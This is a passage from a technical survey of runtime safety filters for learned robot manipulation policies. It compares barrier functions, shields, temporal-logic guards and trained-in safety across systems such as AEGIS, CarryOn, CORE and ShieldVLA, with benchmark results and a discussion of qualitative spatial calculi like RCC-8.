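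RCC-8 fits this method better than it fits the relation game. Let S be all the space the knife would sweep if the policy acted for one more step and the arm then braked, and let Z cover everywhere the person's zone could reach before the arm stops. The program permits the action only if S {DC, EC} Z, meaning that the two regions are disconnected or touch only at their boundaries. If the arm later has to brake, the knife sweeps a region within S. Composing {TPP, NTPP, EQ} with {DC, EC} gives {DC, EC}, which proves that the knife stays out of the zone during braking. Speed and braking distance affect the check only through the shape of S. This design has not been tested.

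### Assumptions and guarantees

| Method | What the engineer supplies | What it guarantees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| game over relations alone | continuity constraints | nothing, if the arm needs room to brake | DC covers both safe and hopeless states |
| finite game with speeds and extended zones | a conservative finite model | temporal safety rules, while the model holds | the number of states grows quickly |
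| LTL modulo theories | constraints and a predictable model of motion | the same, for continuous values | solver time and undecidable comparisons |
| control barrier function | equations of motion and a valid h | h stays at or above zero | finding h, especially near moving people |
| backup controller | a verified backup and a prediction of its motion | every permitted action leaves a safe way out | frequent interruptions if the backup is cautious |

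The choice between a barrier function and a shield depends partly on the rule. A barrier function suits "stay out of the zone", which concerns only the current state. It would need an extra variable for elapsed time to enforce "leave the zone within two seconds", whereas a shield's specification automaton already counts the steps. Braking is not always an adequate backup. Under the second rule, a knife that stops inside the zone would still be there when the two seconds are up, so the verified controller has to be able to withdraw it.

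## Which safeguards are used on learned robot policies today?

Researchers have built many safeguards for learned policies since 2025, and they differ most in how much a user can specify. Some guard against whichever object a vision-language model identifies as a hazard. Others accept a full temporal logic formula, and a few have no written rules.

### Keeping the arm away from an object

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes AEGIS, a filter between a VLA model and the arm. A vision-language model uses the task instruction and a view of the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way, so the user writes no rule. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn its pixels into points in space. The program fits the smallest ellipsoid around those points and another around the gripper. A control barrier function, with h as the gap between the two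 ellipsoids, then changes the policy's commands as little as possible to keep that gap open.

The filter requires dh/dt ≥ −10h, so a gripper heading straight for the obstacle at 0.2 m/s starts to slow only when the gap is 2 cm. That is enough to prevent a collision if the arm reaches each commanded velocity instantly, as the filter's motion model assumes.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper never hits the obstacle, provided that the vision-language model picks the right object and that both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The second condition may not hold, because their software removes noise by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre, which could include the handle of a mug. The proof also covers only one obstacle and leaves out the rest of the arm.

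*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS by covering the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids. It also follows the hazard by tracking points on it from image to image. On a set of still scenes, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the share of episodes with collisions from 31% to 25%.

CarryOn (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the object in the gripper away from obstacles, which matters if that object is a knife. It predicts where the gripper and its load will go over the policy's next chunk of actions, and releases only the actions before the first one that would bring either too close to an obstacle. If the first action is unsafe, the arm retreats a little. The gripper may touch the object it has to pick up, and the load may touch its destination. Everything else counts as an obstacle,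 including shapes that the vision system can't identify.

The table gives simulation results for π0.5, a widely used VLA model. AEGIS ran on SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 tabletop scenes with obstacles. Agarwal used similar scenes and moved the hazard in five of six conditions. CarryOn ran on scenes from another benchmark, *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), with a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on safe demonstrations. Because the tests differ, the rows do not show which filter is best.

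| Filter | Episodes with a violation, without → with | Task success, without → with | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% | 0.4 ms for the barrier alone |
| multi-link filter | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% | 2.2 ms for the barrier, 3.6 ms for tracking |
| CarryOn | 52.6% → 6.1% | 25.3% → 25.6%, counting only episodes without a violation | 21 ms for the filter, 171 ms for perception |

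The AEGIS result seems reliable. Agarwal reran its public code with a different vision-language model and found collisions in 30.75% of episodes, very close to the original figure. Task success rose because, without the safeguard, the arm often knocks an obstacle into the way of its target.

Agarwal's tests suggest that perception explains only some of the remaining collisions, although Hu and colleagues blame it for most of them. In one moving-hazard condition, the multi-link filter had collisions in 22% of episodes when it relied on cameras, and still had them in 18% when it received the hazard's exact shape and motion. The filter only approximates how the arm's links will move, and its barrier condition does not include the hazard's speed. If no command satisfies all five constraints, the filter executes the policy's original command. Agarwal therefore claims no guarantee for moving hazards.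 In these tests, a collision means that the hazard moved by more than a millimetre, so many collisions were light nudges.

A person's hand would be much harder to avoid than these hazards, which moved at 5 cm/s, or about 1 cm between the tracker's quarter-second updates. At 1.6 m/s, the speed the industrial separation formula assumes for a person, a hand would move 40 cm between updates. AEGIS and the multi-link filter also choose their hazard only once, at the start of an episode, so if someone reaches across the board a minute later, neither filter has an ellipsoid for the hand.

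CarryOn processes the scene again for every action chunk, so it could account for a hand that has just entered the scene. If perception, policy and filter run one after another, they take about 240 ms. In that time, an arm moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it close a gap of 62 cm.

CarryOn's shield mostly turned dangerous failures into harmless ones. The share of episodes that ended with neither a violation nor a completed task rose from 22% without the shield to 68% with it. The shield did better in tests on a real arm with an obstacle in the way, where the unshielded policy never finished without contact in 20 attempts and the shielded policy finished without contact every time. Agarwal's filter reduced contact on a real arm from 11 of 16 episodes to 3, while completed placements fell from 13 to 11.

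Another approach applies the constraints while π0.5 generates its actions, instead of correcting the actions afterwards. English, Zheng and Ewetz (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching*, compared this approach with AEGIS on eight SafeLIBERO scenes. On average, 84% of episodes were collision-free with the new approach, against 75% with AEGIS, but the new approach's rate ranged from 46% to 100% across the scenes. Episodes in one scene averaged 484 steps, whereas Hu and colleagues stopped theirs at 300, so the two papers' success rates may not be comparable.

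### Turning "around" and "between" into a barrier

A robot can avoid a wet-floor sign and still drive onto the wet floor. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a system that infers safety rules from camera images. A vision-language model combines object names with four spatial operators to form predicates, and lists which of the areas they describe are safe and which are unsafe. A second network labels the image, and each predicate then selects a set of pixels.

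| Operator | Pixels selected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ON | a surface that the robot can travel on | ON(floor) is safe |
| NEAR | the object itself | NEAR(desk) is unsafe |
| AROUND | the object and a border around it | AROUND(wet floor sign) is unsafe |
| BETWEEN | the smallest convex area that encloses several objects | BETWEEN(traffic cones) is unsafe |

The program combines all the safe sets and removes every pixel in an unsafe set. Despite its name, NEAR(desk) covers no space beside the desk, so a rule that needs a margin has to use AROUND. AROUND adds a border in the image, so a border with a fixed pixel width would cover more floor around a distant sign than around a close one.

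Depth readings then project the pixels onto a floor map with 20 cm cells. For each cell, the program computes

P(safe) = safe observations / (safe + unsafe observations)

and treats the cell as safe if the result is at least 0.5. The barrier function h is the distance from the robot to the edge of the safe area, positive inside and negative outside. The robot may approach that edge at up to 0.25 m/s from a metre away.

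Counting observations filters out isolated errors but makes the map slow to change. Suppose the robot has recorded a cell as safe 200 times when someone puts a warning sign next to it. If the old counts stay in the map, the robot needs more than 200 unsafe observations before it avoids the cell.

In 60 simulated trials, half the tasks would have led the robot into a hazard of this kind. CORE succeeded in 93% of the hazardous tasks and 97% of the harmless ones. An ordinary obstacle filter completed all the harmless tasks but prevented no violations. When a language model had to write the rules before seeing the scene, the system prevented only 17% of violations. On a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot, CORE succeeded in 87% of both kinds of task. The controller was a conventional waypoint follower, so these results are not direct evidence about neural policies. However, CORE's filter does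 not require information about the controller's internals.

Ravichandran and colleagues derive a guarantee that 90% of trajectories stay safe under CORE. The guarantee assumes that the robot starts with 4 metres of clear space and that the vision-language model detects hazards as reliably as it did during calibration. The model takes 4.1 seconds to process each image, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than 6 metres in that time. CORE is therefore suitable for avoiding cones and signs, but much too slow to respond to a hand near a knife.

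### Safeguards that use temporal logic

RoboGuard, which Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues introduced in 2025, guards a language model that plans a robot's tasks. A separate language model turns general safety rules into LTL formulas about the objects in the robot's surroundings. A synthesis program then changes any plan that conflicts with the formulas. RoboGuard can stop a robot from carrying out a dangerous plan, but it does not filter a VLA model's individual motor commands.

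Torshizi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *STeP*, have a vision-language model write an STL formula for the whole task. Some parts of the formula apply throughout, such as keeping out of an area, and others are goals with time windows. A conventional planner finds a path. Ten times a second, the controller then looks 1.6 seconds ahead and chooses the movement with the lowest value of

distance from the path + effort − λ × robustness

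where λ sets how much the formula's margin matters. Robustness is only one term in this sum, so the controller can accept a small violation to stay closer to its path. A monitor sends the violated rule and its margin back to the vision-language model, which can then write a new plan.

STeP replaces the learned policy instead of guarding it. On 49 simulated tasks with extra rules, it broke a rule in 20% of runs and completed 88% of the tasks. SmolVLA, a small VLA model, broke a rule in 53% and completed 35%. This comparison favours STeP because it read the exact positions of objects from the simulator. In a fairer test with STeP's planner and controller, the language model wrote a cost function instead of a formula. Violations rose to 55%, so the formula itself seems to matter. On standard tasks without extra rules, STeP succeeded 82% of the time and π0.5 97%.

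*Logic-VLA* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and trains the policy to take formulas as input. It converts an STL formula into a graph of its operators and feeds the graph to π0.5 alongside the image and the instruction. Training starts with flights that satisfy a formula, then uses pairs of flights where one satisfies it and the other doesn't. The tests used a simulated quadcopter.

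| Formulas | Satisfied by ordinary π0.5 | Satisfied by Logic-VLA |
|---|---|---|
| seen in training | 41% | 82% |
| familiar structure, new numbers | 50% | 75% |
| new structure | 57% | 82% |

Success at the original navigation task fell by less than two percentage points. Training the policy to maximise robustness directly reduced success much more. With a strong weight on robustness, the policy satisfied 79% of the familiar formulas, but task success fell from 91% to 45%, probably because the policy kept increasing the margin after it had already satisfied the rule.

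Logic-VLA can learn to follow a rule written as a formula, but it has no mechanism to enforce it. Even in the best test, it violated the formula in 18% of flights. The formulas contain only limits on the drone's x, y and z coordinates, so they can't express rules that refer to a person. The policy also executes 40 actions, or four seconds of flight, between observations.

### Systems without written rules

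Despite its name, ShieldVLA has no shield at run time. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train safety into the policy with a second network, called a critic, that estimates

V(s) = max over policies of the smallest value of γᵗ ℓ(s_t) over all future steps t

where ℓ is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and γ, slightly below 1, gives less weight to the distant future. If V is negative, no policy can avoid an eventual violation. While the critic judges the policy's action safe, training rewards only task progress. Otherwise it rewards only getting back to safety.

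ℓ comes from a vision-language model's ratings rather than a user's definition. The model rates each training image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is, and the program calibrates these ratings with one label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened.

Tayal and Nambi compared their method with SafeVLA, which instead subtracts a penalty for unsafe behaviour throughout training. On a simulated wheeled robot, their method reached the goal without any violation in 54% of episodes, compared with 34% for SafeVLA and 30% for ordinary fine-tuning. On a simulated arm that had to reach past a cylinder, the figures were 45%, 34% and 10%. Across five environments, their method's accumulated safety cost was 21% to 74% lower than SafeVLA's. The finished policy needs no extra computation, but it has no guarantee of safety.

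*ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead guards against camera images that no longer match what the robot is doing. The program uses the arm's recent movements to predict how the image should change. If the image does not match the prediction, the program tries to repair the image or limits the arm's motion. If the camera has frozen, it stops the arm. The tests were run in simulation with π0, the predecessor of π0.5, as the policy.

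| Disturbance | Task success without ActFovea | With ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| none | 93% | 93–94% |
| a pattern over part of the image | 49% | 90% |
| images three frames late | 76% | 86% |
| gradual drift in the actions | 83% | 90% |

ActFovea stopped the arm after two more small movements in all 2,000 episodes with a frozen camera. This would help any monitor that otherwise treats an old image as current. However, ActFovea does not check for collisions, and the arm may stop while holding a knife inside someone's protective zone.

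### Should safety be inside or outside the policy?

Kim and colleagues argue that robots that use foundation models need guardrails separate from the model. Foundation models, which include VLA models, are large networks trained on broad data. Kim and colleagues say a guardrail must check every command before it reaches the motors, and engineers must be able to test and update it without retraining the policy. It also needs one part that rejects inappropriate plans and another that corrects unsafe movements.

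They illustrate this with a robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A plan filter might reject "hot object near a child" and stop the robot while it still holds the pan. A collision filter would let the robot continue, but with the same clearance it uses for any obstacle. If the two filters work together, the plan filter can widen the child's keep-out zone from 0.3 to 1 metre, and the collision filter can steer the pan to a counter farther away.

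The argument for training safety into the policy is that a filter can't supply a better plan. Hu and colleagues found that AEGIS sometimes pushes the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, and the policy then behaves erratically. In Agarwal's still scenes, the share of episodes in which the arm avoided the hazard but failed its task rose from 1.5% to 22%. A policy trained to avoid hazards can plan around them from the start, and may also avoid hazards that no rule covers.

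CarryOn provides the best evidence on this question because it tests fine-tuning and the shield on the same 900 episodes. Ordinary π0.5 broke a safety constraint in 71% of them. Fine-tuning on 19,664 safe demonstrations lowered this to 53%, the shield alone to 23%, and both together to 6%. Fine-tuning did more to increase the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task without a violation, raising it from 7% to 25%, compared with 15% for the shield alone. An engineer would therefore want both, since each improves a different outcome more.

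These results don't prove that an external guardrail will always be necessary. The fine-tuning data contained only safe demonstrations, and *LIBERO-Safety* names the lack of unsafe examples as a limitation. ShieldVLA learns from unsafe states, and Tayal and Nambi compared it with VisionCBF, a runtime filter on top of a fixed policy. ShieldVLA succeeded more often in all five environments. With the simulated arm, for example, it succeeded in 45% of episodes, compared with 29% for VisionCBF. Its safety cost was lower in three environments, almost the same in one and higher in one. Tayal and Nambi did not test AEGIS or CarryOn's shield, so it remains unclear whether training can replace every external filter. The other argument for a guardrail is that an engineer can inspect a distance threshold but not a learned behavior stored in billions of weights.

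That argument is weaker if the guardrail also depends on a foundation model. Kim and colleagues warn that two such models may share training data and so make the same mistakes. AEGIS, the multi-link filter, CarryOn and CORE all use vision-language models to decide what counts as a hazard or what the arm may touch. In one of Agarwal's tests, the model gave the same plausible but wrong name in six of 624 episodes, and the filter guarded the wrong object.

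### Do any of these systems use a qualitative calculus?

A search of the main text of the papers on AEGIS, the multi-link filter, CarryOn, CORE, STeP, Logic-VLA, ShieldVLA and ActFovea found no composition table, algebraic closure or tractable subset. The search did not cover commercial products or other research systems, which may use them.

One likely reason is that the sensors already supply more than the calculi need. From a depth camera's point positions, a program can compute the gap between gripper and obstacle in well under a millisecond. A barrier function needs that gap in metres and its rate of change, and converting the gap to DC would discard both.

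These systems also track very few objects. AEGIS compares only two ellipsoids, and composition needs at least three objects. The multi-link filter has six ellipsoids but directly measures all five gaps it uses. Algebraic closure would add nothing, because all the relations come from one set of shapes.

CarryOn and CORE come closest to a qualitative specification. CarryOn's contact rules specify whether each pair of objects may touch, which could be written in RCC-8 as {DC, EC} if contact is allowed and {DC} if it is not. CORE's operators name regions, which its program combines with unions and differences. Neither system derives a new relation from two known ones.

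That kind of inference would help when a robot knows about an object that its cameras can't see, as with the hidden hand. If someone tells the robot that a glass is inside a closed cardboard box, AEGIS has no points to fit an ellipsoid to, but composition shows that a gripper clear of the box is also clear of the glass. The advantage over hand-written checks grows with the number of such facts.

It would also help when a language model writes the rules, because algebraic closure can detect conflicts like the one over the strawberry before the arm moves. STeP has no such check. If its formula required a mug to stay inside a tray, a book to stay clear of the tray and the mug to end up touching the book, STeP could start the task and detect the conflict only when the time window for the last step ran out.
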